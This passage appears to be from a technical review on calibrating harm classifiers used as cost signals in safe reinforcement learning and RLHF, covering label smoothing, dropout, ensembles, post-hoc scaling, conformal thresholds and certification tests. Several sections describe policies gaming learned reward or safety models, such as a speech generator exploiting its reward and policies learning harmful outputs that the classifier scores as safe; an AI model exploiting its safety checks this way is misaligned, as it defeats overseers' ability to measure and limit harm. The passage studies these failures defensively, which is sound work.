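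Planners that follow the classifier's gradient gain nothing in the ideal case either, because label smoothing multiplies the gradient of the cost by exactly 1 − α. The factor q(1 − q) does rise, from 0.001 at an unsmoothed score of 0.001 to 0.0475 at a smoothed score of 0.05, but the logit also changes more slowly with the action, which more than offsets the rise.

Label smoothing changes the spacing of the logits, which matters to a developer who uses them as the cost, as Safe RLHF does. Smoothing at α = 0.1 discourages a logit of +20, so one extreme reply can no longer dominate the average. It also brings the logits of low-risk replies closer together. True risks of 0.001 and 0.01 have logits 2.3 apart, but ideal smoothing reduces the gap to 0.16.

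Any improvement in how the classifier orders actions must therefore come from learning a different function that overfits less. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) gives a small example, in which a three-layer network learned to sort points on a plane into three classes. With hard labels, the network was highly confident almost everywhere, even far from the training points, but with α = 0.05 it was highly confident only near them. The researchers then moved a point step by step until the network was over 95 per cent confident that the point belonged to another class. The point ended 3.23 units from the nearest training example with the hard-label network and 0.65 units away with the smoothed one. A policy searches for low-cost actions in a similar way, so smoothing might keep it closer to actions that people have labelled safe. A toy problem is weak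 evidence for this, but it shows how reduced overfitting could help a policy when rescaling cannot.

### Calibration improves for an awkward reason

Müller and colleagues measured calibration with and without label smoothing on two image datasets and one translation task. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant.

| Task | ECE with hard labels | ECE with label smoothing | ECE with temperature scaling |
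| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, 100 classes | 0.150 | 0.024 (α = 0.05) | 0.021 |
| Images, 1,000 classes | 0.071 | 0.035 (α = 0.1) | 0.022 |
| English to German | 0.056 | 0.019 (α = 0.1) | 0.018 |

Label smoothing reduced calibration error by at least half in each case, and temperature scaling reduced it slightly more. A developer who only wants calibrated scores can therefore use temperature scaling instead of smoothing the labels.

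The ideal smoothed output deliberately differs from the true probability, so these gains probably arise because two errors cancel. Overfitting pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, smoothing pulls them back, and the right α makes the two effects roughly equal on new data. Inverting the smoothing formula can then give the wrong cost, because inversion assumes that the network reached its smoothed ideal. Suppose that overfitting has already offset the smoothing, so that 5 per cent of new actions scored at the floor of 0.05 are harmful. Inversion would set the cost of all these actions to 0, including the harmful ones. Before inverting, the developer has to check on held-out labels how often actions scored near the floor cause harm.

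### Less detail in the scores

Müller and colleagues also found that label smoothing erases information about individual examples. A network trained on hard labels placed the images of each class in a broad cluster, where one picture of a poodle could be closer to the fish cluster than another. With smoothing, the training images of each class formed a tight cluster equally distant from the other classes, and those differences between images almost disappeared.

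The loss showed up in distillation, where a small network learns to copy the outputs of a larger one. On handwritten digits, a large network trained with dropout and hard labels had a test error of 0.67 per cent, and the small network that copied it had 0.74 per cent. With label smoothing in place of dropout, the large network's error fell to 0.59 per cent, but the small network's rose to 0.91 per cent. A policy is similar to the small network in that it learns from differences between scores, including differences among actions with the same label.

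To measure how much information label smoothing removes, Müller and colleagues estimated how many bits the difference between two logits carried about which of 600 training images had produced it. Late in training the estimate was only slightly above one bit, which is the information in the class label alone. A safety classifier that behaved this way would still separate harmful actions from harmless ones, but its output would contain little information about how harmful an action was. However, the estimate covers only training images. On new images the clusters spread out again and the network showed a full range of confidence, so the classifier may lose less information when a policy takes new actions.

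In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024), Xia, Laurent and colleagues studied selective classification, in which a system acts only on its most confident predictions. Errors should therefore rank below correct predictions in confidence, which is closer to what a cost function needs. The researchers trained an image network on photographs and tested it on a mix of photographs and unfamiliar sketches. Among the 9,088 most confident predictions, a tenth of the total, the network trained on hard labels made 168 errors. With label smoothing, it made 470 at α = 0.1 and 905 at α = 0.3. The error rate rose most on the sketches, from 6.4 to 17.8 per cent at α = 0.1, even though smoothing had lowered the error rate over all predictions. A policy also exposes a safety classifier to unfamiliar inputs, and when the classifier confidently misses something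 unsafe, that error ranks among its safest scores.

Xia and colleagues explain the damage through the training gradient. For a single harm logit, smoothing changes the average slope of the loss by α(p − 0.5), where p is the true risk. Suppose the classifier currently scores two actions as equally safe, but one is harmless and the other has a true risk of 0.9. At α = 0.1, smoothing adds an upward push of 0.05 to the harmless action's logit and weakens the upward push on the dangerous action's logit by 0.04. Both changes make the two actions harder to separate in training. A network that could fit every example perfectly would still rank them correctly in the end, so the damage falls on regions that the network fits poorly.

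Their two-class tests most closely resemble a safety classifier. Smoothing worsened the ranking of errors on film reviews and on two sets of customer records. The effect on the customer records was smaller than on images, and there were too few errors to measure it precisely. These tests used α = 0.6, which sets the targets at 0.3 and 0.7, so they are weak evidence about the milder smoothing that most developers use.

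Xia and colleagues recovered most of the lost ranking by dividing the logits by their overall size after training. This cannot help a classifier with one harm logit. In the two-class case, logits centred on zero are negatives of each other, so dividing them by their size gives every action the same confidence.

### Labels that soften during training

Ordinary smoothing treats every example alike, including those whose labels are beyond doubt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, soften each label according to what the model has learned. After each pass through the data, they replace the label with a mixture of its old value and the model's current prediction:

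$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\hat p.$$

Iterative smoothing was designed for reward models, where the label y records which of two replies a person preferred. Suppose reply A has a true reward of 1 and reply C a reward of 0. Under the standard model of choice, a person still prefers C 27 per cent of the time. If the data contain only one comparison and it favours C, a hard label pushes the estimated rewards apart in the wrong direction without limit. Under iterative smoothing, a single comparison barely changes the model's prediction, which stays near 0.5, and the label drifts towards 0.5 too. A pair with 1,000 comparisons changes the prediction before its labels have had time to drift.

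Zhu and colleagues show that, in their simplified equations, all labels eventually reach 0.5 and all reward differences reach zero. The method is therefore useful only after the model has learned the common pairs and before it has forgotten them.

They also used PPO to train a language model with 125 million parameters against reward models of three sizes. A separate model with six billion parameters supplied the training preferences and scored the policy. The policy's score began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models but kept rising with iterative smoothing. For each method they used the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping alone does not explain the gain. This is good evidence that softer labels can help a policy, but the experiment had no cost function or budget and used a model in place of human judges.

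The method could also compromise safety when examples are rare. A lone surprising label is often noise in a preference dataset, but in a harm dataset it may be the only example of a serious danger. Suppose the classifier scores such an action at 0.02 and fails to learn from its label of 1. With β = 0.7, the value that Zhu and colleagues used for language models, the label falls to 0.31 after one pass, 0.11 after two and 0.05 after three, by which point it nearly matches the classifier's mistaken score. A developer who uses the method should hold the harmful labels fixed, or have people recheck any label that falls this far.

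### Labels from annotators' votes

Training on annotators' vote shares also softens the labels and, unlike smoothing, preserves how much the annotators agreed. If six of ten annotators call one action harmful and all ten call another harmful, the vote shares are 0.6 and 1.0, whereas smoothing the majority label at α = 0.1 gives both actions a target of 0.95.

Vote shares do not prevent overconfidence by themselves. Three annotators will often agree, and a share of 3 out of 3 pushes the logit up for ever, just as a hard label does. Adding one imaginary vote to each side gives

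$$\tilde y = \frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

where k of n annotators chose "harmful". This is label smoothing with α = 2/(n + 2), so the amount of smoothing shrinks as the evidence grows. Three unanimous votes give a target of 0.8 and ten give 0.92. With few annotators this smoothing is far too strong for a long run of steps, since a harmless action that three people have cleared gets a target of 0.2. The developer can replace the imaginary votes with smaller fractions, split in proportion to how common each label is.

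Votes take more work than smoothing, because several people have to judge each action. Votes measure disapproval, so they make most sense as a cost for text, where harm is largely a matter of judgement. For a robot that might drop a glass, repeated trials of the same action are a better source of graded targets.

### Dropout during training

Dropout works on the network itself. For each training example it draws a random mask that sets some units to zero:

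$$h_i' = \frac{m_i\,h_i}{1-\rho},$$

where h_i is a unit's output, ρ is the dropout rate, and m_i is 0 with probability ρ and 1 otherwise. At a rate of 0.2, a fifth of the units are off on average, and dividing by 0.8 keeps the expected total the same. Once training is over, the developer normally turns dropout off and uses every unit. *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020) lists dropout, together with penalties on large weights and data augmentation, among the usual defences against overconfidence.

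Dropout can discourage extra confidence. Suppose that three units contribute +3, +3 and −4 to the logit of a harmful action, for a total of 2. Without dropout, doubling all the weights lowers the loss, because the total rises to 4. With dropout, some masks remove only one of the positive contributions, which makes the total negative and the classification wrong. Doubling the weights raises the loss on those passes, which discourages further growth. If all three contributions were positive, no mask would reverse the sign and the logit could keep growing. Dropout therefore sets no fixed ceiling on the logit like label smoothing's 2.94, but it also leaves the targets at 0 and 1, so it adds no penalty for harmless steps.

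Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) used dropout in a safety classifier for a robot planner in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*. Their simulated robot had to push a block towards a goal while staying in a lane and out of a forbidden disc. The classifier, which had about 116,000 parameters, estimated the probability that each predicted movement would break either rule. They applied dropout at a rate of 0.2 after both hidden layers, added weight decay, and ended training when validation loss stopped improving. They did not rebalance the classes, which avoids one source of inflated scores.

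When avoiding the disc took priority over the lane, the robot entered the disc on 10.4 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.5 per cent when the planner had exact distances and positions. Part of that gap comes from the learned model that predicted the robot's movements, so the gap does not measure the classifier's error alone. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues compared planners and orders of priority at a single dropout rate, so the experiment illustrates normal practice but cannot show whether dropout helped.

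### Repeated passes and a cautious cost

A developer can also leave dropout on after training and score the same action several times. Each pass uses a different mask, so the scores vary, and the variation gives a rough measure of the classifier's uncertainty. Suppose five passes give 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.98 and 0.70. The mean is 0.844 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Averaging the logits and then applying the sigmoid would give 0.93, which is roughly what a single pass with all the units on might return. The repeated passes lower the estimate because two of the masks produced much less confident scores.

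The passes are more valuable at the low end, where they can expose a miss. An action with scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.30, 0.001 and 0.05 would probably look safe on a single pass. Its mean is 0.071 and its standard deviation is 0.13. A cautious developer could use the mean plus a multiple k of the spread:

$$c = \min\big(1,\ \bar p + k\,s\big).$$

At k = 1, the cost of this action is 0.20. The first action would reach the cap of 1. But if all five passes had given 0.001, the spread would be zero and the cost would stay at 0.001, even if the action were dangerous. Repeated passes detect a confident miss only when dropping different units changes the score.

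The cautious cost no longer estimates the probability of harm, so its sum is not the expected number of harms. If 100 harmless actions each have a mean of 0.001 and a spread of 0.01, the total cautious cost is 1.1, while the total mean cost is 0.1. Under the cautious cost, the policy again cannot meet a budget of 0.5. It is safer to use the cautious cost to guide the policy and the plain mean, after a calibration check, to update λ.

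Randomised smoothing, a related technique described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), keeps the network fixed and adds random noise to the classifier's input. The verdict is the class the network predicts most often over many noisy copies of the input. If that class leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees the same verdict for every input within a certain distance of the original, whether or not the verdict is correct.

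### Random scores in policy training

If dropout stays on while the policy trains and the classifier scores each action with a single pass, the same action can get a cost of 0.99 one time and 0.60 the next. This noise has little effect on the multiplier step, which averages over many actions. With 1,000 independent scores, a standard deviation of 0.18 per score leaves an error of only about 0.006 in the average.

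Noise affects the policy step more because that step compares actions. The difference between two scores that each have a spread of 0.18 has a spread of 0.26. If the real difference in risk is 0.08, the algorithm must average about 40 comparisons to reduce the noise to half that size. Standardising costs within a group magnifies this noise, so even eight identical replies would get clearly different cost advantages.

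A planner that picks the lowest-scoring of many candidates tends to pick one whose dropout mask happened to lower its score. If 100 equally risky candidates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score will be about 0.125 below the true risk on average.

Noise can also make a planner too cautious. In a separate two-dimensional test, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues added random errors to the exact distances their planner used. Over five runs, the robot broke no rules but never reached its goal. This is probably because the planner judges a plan by its worst step, so a single error can make a safe plan look unsafe. A classifier trained on only half of the workspace produced the same excessive caution. Whether noisy scores make a planner unsafe or too cautious therefore depends on how the algorithm combines them.

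The simplest solution is to turn dropout off so that the policy trains on a fixed cost function. A developer who wants to keep the repeated passes can draw five dropout masks once and apply the same five to every action in a comparison. Much of the error the actions share then cancels.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several classifiers trained separately from different random starting weights. The score is the average of their outputs, and the spread is how much those outputs differ. Training five classifiers takes five times as much compute as training the one network that dropout needs, but scoring an action takes five passes with either method.

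In return, the ensemble gives the same action the same score every time, which removes the random noise from policy training. Separately trained networks can also differ more from each other than masked versions of one network. Xia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reliably improved the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues mention an earlier planner for constrained control that used an ensemble's predictions to judge the safety of candidate actions.

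An ensemble reduces the error that comes from randomness in training but not the error that comes from the dataset, because all its members learn from the same labels. If annotators never saw a certain hazard, or consistently labeled it safe, five networks can all be confidently wrong about it.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measures how label smoothing or dropout in a harm classifier affects the reward and violations of a policy trained against it. The closest is *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a speech generator by passing gradients through a model that recognises emotions. The generator learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised its reward but made the speech sound worse.

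To prevent this, Wang and colleagues retrained the emotion model with label smoothing (α = 0.1), blended training clips and small adversarial perturbations. Twenty listeners then rated the generator's naturalness at 3.81 out of 5, up from 3.61, and its emotional expression at 3.78, up from 3.65. The researchers tested smoothing on its own only for its effect on the emotion model's accuracy, which rose by less than one percentage point on two datasets and from 64.4 to 72.8 per cent on a third. Most of the further gain on that third dataset came from the blended clips. The listening test compared all three changes together with none of them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from smoothing.

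A decisive experiment would need a simulator that computes the true cost but doesn't reveal it to the policy. The benchmarks that Low and Kumar used already work this way. The researchers would use the same labels to train a plain classifier, one with label smoothing (α = 0.1), one with a dropout rate of 0.2, one with both, and an ensemble. A policy trained on the true cost would serve as a reference. Each version would need several random seeds for both the classifier and the policy, because a single classifier that happened to train well could decide the outcome.

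The researchers would also have to recalibrate every classifier on the same held-out data before using it to train a policy. Otherwise, the smoothed versions would do worse simply because they assign a cost of 0.05 to harmless steps. After recalibration, a difference between policies would reflect how well the classifiers rank actions and how well they generalize to new ones. The researchers could also flip 5 per cent of the labels in one version of the dataset to test whether smoothing helps mainly when annotators make mistakes.

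Results should report reward alongside true violations. In an ablation in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), one version of the method had an average cost of 1.27 and an average reward of 0.19. Another cut the cost to 0.58, but its reward fell to 0.05, so much of its safety may have come from doing very little. Training each version under several budgets would give curves of violations against reward, which researchers could compare at equal reward. They should also record the measured cost, since smoothing and dropout are meant to prevent a gap between measured and true cost.

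If the smoothed classifier and the corrected plain one produced the same curve, smoothing would have done no more than rescale the score. If smoothing gave fewer violations at the same reward, it would have improved the ordering of actions. The result of Xia and colleagues makes a third outcome quite possible, in which smoothing improves calibration but adds violations. Telling these outcomes apart takes many test runs. For example, an 80 per cent chance, the customary standard, of detecting the difference between a policy that causes harm in 10 per cent of runs and one that does so in 5 per cent requires about 435 runs of each.

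### Choosing α and the dropout rate

Until someone runs that experiment, developers should use α = 0 as the default for label smoothing and change it only if held-out data justify doing so. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, link the benefit of smoothing to mislabelled training data, so smoothing helps less when the labels have been carefully checked. Their theory also predicts a single best α for a given problem.

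Random labelling errors also act as smoothing. If annotators flip 5 per cent of labels, the average label of a harmless action is 0.05, the same as with perfect labels and α = 0.1. Adding α = 0.1 raises the ideal score of that action to 0.095. Inverting the smoothing formula reduces it only to 0.05, not to 0, so 100 harmless steps still have a total cost of 5.

Longer runs also need a smaller α, because the total cost of harmless steps grows with the length of the run. At α = 0.01, 100 harmless steps add 0.5 to the cost, compared with 5 at α = 0.1, and smoothing still keeps the logits within ±5.3. An α of 0.05 or 0.1 is less of a problem for single replies, where costs don't accumulate. Smoothing can also expose private training data, which matters if the classifier was trained on footage from cameras in people's homes. In face recognition, Struppek and colleagues found that α = 0.1 raised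 the success rate of an attack that reconstructs people's faces from 81.8 to 92.9 per cent on one dataset.

Dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are reasonable to compare on a small classifier. Higher rates are not unusual, and Roldan Sanchez and colleagues used 0.5 in the network that estimated the distance to the goal. The right rate depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. If the rate is too high, the classifier can't learn to distinguish safe actions from harmful ones.

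The developer should compare dropout and smoothing settings on the same kind of labelled sample as the calibration test, after correcting for any smoothing. Without that correction, cross-entropy puts smoothed classifiers at a disadvantage, because every harmless action scored at 0.05 adds to the loss. Müller and colleagues saw this in translation, where smoothing improved calibration but worsened the likelihood. Accuracy and ECE are also poor guides, because both can improve while the classifier confidently misses more harmful actions. The developer should choose the setting that leaves the fewest harmful actions among the lowest scores, and should test it with dropout on or off to match what the policy will encounter.

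## Correcting the scores after training

If a trained classifier is overconfident, a developer can correct its scores without retraining it, by fitting a small function to labelled actions the classifier has not seen. The usual corrections can fix scores that are too high or too low, but they cannot separate two actions with the same logit. Other methods limit how often the classifier, the training data or the finished policy may fail. Their guarantees hold for data that resemble the test sample, but a policy in training keeps changing which actions occur.

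### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant, T:

$$p' = \sigma(z/T).$$

A temperature T above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The developer picks the T that minimizes cross-entropy loss on the held-out labels. Because T is the only number to fit, a few hundred labels can be enough if they include a fair number of harmful actions.

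Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive constant. This changes neither the order of the logits nor their signs, so no score crosses 0.5. If the cost is the logit and its average may not exceed zero, as in Safe RLHF, temperature scaling does not change which policies meet the limit.

The delivery robot's saturated classifier scored actions A, B and C at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.997, when their true risks were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and changes the scores to 0.031, 0.052 and 0.948. Under the budget of 0.06, the best policy then takes B on 99 per cent of trips and C on the rest. This policy causes harm on 10.3 per cent of trips, down from 11.7 per cent before the correction. No temperature can lower C's score to 0.40, because temperature scaling keeps C's logit positive and a score of 0.40 needs a negative logit.

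Slightly higher temperatures change the policy abruptly. At a temperature of 2.11, B's score reaches the budget and the policy starts to mix in A. At 2.29, the mixture happens to be the correct even split. Above 2.51, even A scores over 0.06, so no policy can meet the budget and λ rises without limit.

The fitted temperature also depends on which trips the developer labels. With equal numbers of A and B trips, the loss is lowest at a T of 2.25, and the resulting policy causes harm on 6.7 per cent of trips. With equal numbers of A, B and C trips, the large error on C raises T to 5.1, and the budget can no longer be met.

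### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept:

$$p' = \sigma(az+b).$$

The slope a has the same effect as 1/T, and the intercept b shifts every logit by the same amount. The correction for a balanced training set is the special case in which a is 1 and the developer calculates b from the two rates of harm. When neither a nor b is known, the developer fits both by minimizing cross-entropy, which requires somewhat more labels than fitting a temperature.

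Platt scaling can correct C's score because the intercept can move a score across 0.5. When fitted to equal numbers of the three kinds of trip, it gives A, B and C scores of 0.053, 0.064 and 0.403. C is now almost right, but A and B are still much too close together. Matching the true risks would require a slope of 1.54 between A and B but only 0.15 between B and C, which is impossible with one straight line. The result is also fragile, because an error of 0.008 in A's score would make the budget unreachable.

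A line fitted only to A and B would give them the correct scores of 0.02 and 0.10, and would give C a score of almost 1. The robot would then correctly split its choices evenly between A and B, since it should avoid C anyway. Accuracy matters most for the actions that the policy is likely to mix, so a developer may get better results by fitting the low scores separately.

### Isotonic regression

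Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the labelled actions by score and starts with each action in its own group. It then merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher average label. Each action's corrected score is the average label of its final group. If five actions in order of rising score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, the third and fourth merge, and the corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

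With enough labels, this method recovers the true risks of all three actions. The table compares the corrections. Those that need fitting are fitted on equal numbers of A, B and C trips.

| Correction | Scores for A, B and C | Best policy | True rate of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.001, 0.003, 0.997 | 94% B, 6% C | 0.117 |
| Temperature set to 2 | 0.031, 0.052, 0.948 | 99% B, 1% C | 0.103 |
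| Temperature fitted at 5.1 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.76 | None meets the budget; training settles on A | 0.02 |
| Platt scaling | 0.053, 0.064, 0.403 | 37% A, 63% B | 0.070 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.02, 0.10, 0.40 | 50% A, 50% B | 0.06 |

Isotonic regression is flexible, which makes it sensitive to small samples. The chance that A shows at least as many harms as B is 23 per cent with 20 labelled trips of each action and 6 per cent with 50. When this happens, the method gives both actions the same score, so the policy has no incentive to choose A. The method also assigns a cost of 0 to every action that scores below the first harmful example, so the developer should set a minimum cost based on the number of labels. The corrected cost is flat within each step, so gradient-based planners have no gradient to follow there.

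None of the three corrections can help if the classifier scores a dangerous action below a safe one. They also estimate the average risk at each score for the policy that supplied the labels. The corrected score becomes too low if the policy then shifts towards the riskier actions at that score because they earn more reward, as it did when A and B were tied.

### A threshold from ranked scores

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off by ranking the scores of held-out examples, without treating the scores as probabilities. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a robot controller that plans from camera images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and another predicts how actions will change that state. A classifier gives each latent state a score c, which should be positive if the state is safe and negative if it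 breaks a rule, such as a requirement that a rope stay away from an obstacle.

Nath and colleagues set the threshold using only the held-out images that break the rule. For each image, they compute r = max(0, c), which measures how far the classifier's score c wrongly places it on the safe side. The threshold η is the (1 − δ) quantile of these values, where δ is the share of misses the developer will accept. The controller treats a state as safe only if c is at least η.

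Suppose nine rule-breaking images score −2.1, −1.7, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. A cut-off of 0 would let three pass. The values of r are six zeros, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. For a δ of 0.2, the developer sets η to the eighth smallest, 0.5. A tenth rule-breaking image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a probability of 0.2 of taking one of the top two, which it must do to score above 0.5.

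This argument also works for an overconfident classifier. Multiplying every score by four also multiplies the threshold by four, so the same images pass. However, the 20 per cent is an average over possible calibration samples. With nine calibration images, there is about one chance in eight that the chosen threshold lets through more than 35 per cent of rule-breaking states. With 999, the miss rate will almost always be between 17 and 23 per cent.

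A developer could use the threshold to assign a cost of 1 to every state that fails it and 0 to the rest. If the classifier misses at most 20 per cent of harmful states, the measured cost includes at least 80 per cent of the true harm, so a budget of 0.06 limits the true rate of harmful states to 0.075. This bound still holds if harm becomes rarer during training, but it fails if the policy changes which harmful states occur. Optimising for reward among the states that pass will tend to lead the policy to harmful states that the classifier misses. Nath and colleagues made the classifier's images by sampling configurations in a simulator, so the images may not resemble the states that the planner chooses.

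The controller also allows for errors in the predicted latent states. It calculates how far the real state could stray from the plan and raises the required score by a matching margin. It divides δ by the number of steps to limit the chance of failure over the whole plan. For 20 steps and a total δ of 0.1, each step gets 0.005. The calculation then needs at least 199 recorded transitions to give a finite bound.

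Nath and colleagues prove that the real latent states stay within the calculated range for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the controller can handle every error of the allowed size. It also assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their statistics. To make exchangeability more plausible, the planner rejects plans that leave the region where most of the calibration data lie. The theorem does not cover the classifier's mistakes, so a state can stay within its range and still be unsafe.

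In 35 trials of a task that required a robot to keep its gripper below 9 cm, the controller was safe 94 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a version without the margins for prediction error. On the rope task, the figures were 100 per cent with the margins and 69 per cent without them. These comparisons support using the margins but do not isolate the effect of the classifier's threshold.

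Conformal guarantees fit better where one decision does not affect the next case. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the probability that a rule treats a person whom the treatment would harm. The guarantee covers a new person from the same population as those in the original experiment, and treating one patient seldom changes who the next patient will be, whereas a robot's action changes the next state. Jin and Egami also point out that treating people at random with a probability equal to the permitted harm rate would satisfy the guarantee, so a limit on harm does not by itself make a rule useful.

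### A safety test for the finished policy

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test a language model after its training has finished. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, sets aside some prompts and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\bar C + K s_C \le \tau.$$

Here C̄ is the average cost score of a batch of replies, s_C is the standard deviation of those scores and τ is the limit. The factor K grows as the developer demands more confidence and shrinks with larger samples. Chittepu and colleagues enlarge K further because training checks the constraint many times, and a policy could pass one of those checks by luck.

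The trained model then answers the m prompts that were set aside. The cost model scores the replies, and the test computes an upper limit on their expected score:

$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90 per cent confidence and a large sample. If U is at most 0, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

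Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns a model whose expected score exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. As printed, the test compares U with 0 even when τ is below 0, so the proof applies directly only when τ is 0.

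The guarantee covers the learned score, which may not match the true rate of harm. The policy from the earlier example, with 90 per cent of its replies at −5 and 10 per cent at +20, would have a U of −2.0 on 400 test prompts and pass comfortably. The pessimistic constraint would have discouraged this policy, because a batch of 100 replies gives a K of 0.64 and a left-hand side of 2.3, but the guarantee depends only on the test.

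The zero point is also arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. Adding the same constant to every score could turn a pass into a failure.

The test remains valid even if the policy changes during training, because it uses replies from the finished model. However, if the policy has learned to write harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe, the same cost model will pass them in the test. Having people label the test replies would give a limit on actual harm instead. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer trains the model further or users change their prompts. Repeated attempts also weaken it. If a developer tests ten models that all exceed the limit, each on fresh prompts with a δ of 0.1, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 65 per cent.

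In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, every candidate passed and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, so the result agrees with the chosen δ of 0.1 but is only a weak test of it. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged the new method's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29. Both methods used the cost model without safety labels, so the comparison did not test Safe RLHF as Dai and colleagues designed it.

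### A certificate for the training data

When a policy learns only from recorded runs, a developer can check those runs before training. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) train a model on comparisons of short clips and use it to score whole runs for safety. They keep the runs that score above a threshold and train a policy to imitate them. To choose the threshold, they draw 200 runs at random from the full collection and label each by whether its total cost exceeded the budget.

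The procedure starts with the top 15 per cent of runs by safety score, which will include about 30 of the 200 labelled runs. Haroon and Fleming want at most 25 per cent of the selected runs to be unsafe, with a δ of 0.1. If slightly more than a quarter were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among 30 would be just under 10 per cent. The selection therefore passes if at most four of its labelled runs are unsafe. After a pass, the procedure lowers the threshold to admit more runs and tests again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed. If the first selection fails, it returns a selection marked as uncertified.

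The procedure is guaranteed to certify a selection with too many unsafe runs in at most 10 per cent of random draws of the 200 labels. This holds however inaccurate the safety scores are, since poor scores only make refusal more likely. But it does not guarantee that 90 per cent of certificates are correct. If a very unsafe collection received a certificate in only 5 per cent of draws, all of those certificates could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

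The certificate covers a fixed set of recordings, so later training cannot make it false. It does not cover the policy's own cost. A policy that imitates safe runs makes small mistakes, reaches states not in the recordings, and may go over budget there. Haroon and Fleming state this limit and measure the policy's cost separately.

In the experiments, the policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks. The procedure issued certificates on only four tasks, all among those 12. With a simple classifier trained on the 200 labels alone, policies stayed within budget on 11 tasks, so most of the safety came from selecting good runs, which doesn't require the statistical test. The labels came from the benchmark's true cost function, and mistakes in human labels would weaken the guarantee.

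### Error rates on reserved examples

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, limit the probability of harm for each decision. Their system keeps a set of labelled examples, runs the safety classifier on them, and counts how often it gives each verdict to harmful and to harmless cases. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new case with a given verdict is harmful:

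$$P(\text{harm}\mid v) = \frac{P(v\mid \text{harm})\,P(\text{harm})}{P(v\mid \text{harm})\,P(\text{harm}) + P(v\mid \text{safe})\,P(\text{safe})}.$$

Suppose the classifier labels 5 per cent of harmful replies and 90 per cent of harmless ones as harmless, and the developer estimates that 2 per cent of all replies are harmful. A reply labelled harmless then has a 0.11 per cent probability of being harmful, which is within a limit of 1 per cent. The calculation ignores the classifier's stated confidence, so overconfidence does not distort the result, but differences between replies with the same label are lost.

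Kim and colleagues also train the classifier on these examples, so its error rates on them will be lower than on new inputs. To compensate, they assume that each example's logits could be wrong by up to ξ. They count a harmful example as a miss if a change within that range would make it count as harmless. ξ depends on how densely the examples cover the inputs the system will receive, so more data with better coverage allows a smaller ξ.

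Kim and colleagues consider the decision safe if the resulting upper limit on the probability of harm is below the developer's threshold. This relies on the examples covering the relevant inputs, on similar inputs producing similar logits, and on the developer's estimate of how common harm is. The system must also have a safe default action for when no other action passes.

Changes in the policy can make the calculation wrong in two ways. If the share of harmful replies rises from 2 to 20 per cent, a reply labelled harmless has a 1.4 per cent chance of being harmful, which is over the limit. If the share stays at 2 per cent but the policy learns to write harmful replies that the classifier labels harmless half the time, the chance rises to 1.1 per cent. The developer can correct for the higher share by updating one number, but correcting for the new kind of harmful reply requires new labelled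 examples.

Kim and colleagues report 3 collisions in 10 million actions in a reinforcement learning test, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier at similar performance. Their system checks each action before taking it, whereas PPO only trains the policy to avoid harm. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of the whole system, not of better-calibrated scores alone.

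### A test of calibration on a policy's cost

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compared the costs of policies trained with and without a calibration step. They trained a simulated racing car using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description. The car received a small bonus when images matched descriptions of safe driving, and a gate between 0 and 1 controlled the size of the bonus. The simulator supplied the true collision cost throughout.

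Tetteh and Fleming's calibration step adjusted the gate and left the cost unchanged. They took 500 unlabelled images from a car driving at random and measured how much better each matched the safe descriptions than the dangerous ones. They set the gate to 0 at the median of this difference and to 0.5 one interquartile range above or below it. They note that this procedure does not calibrate a probability.

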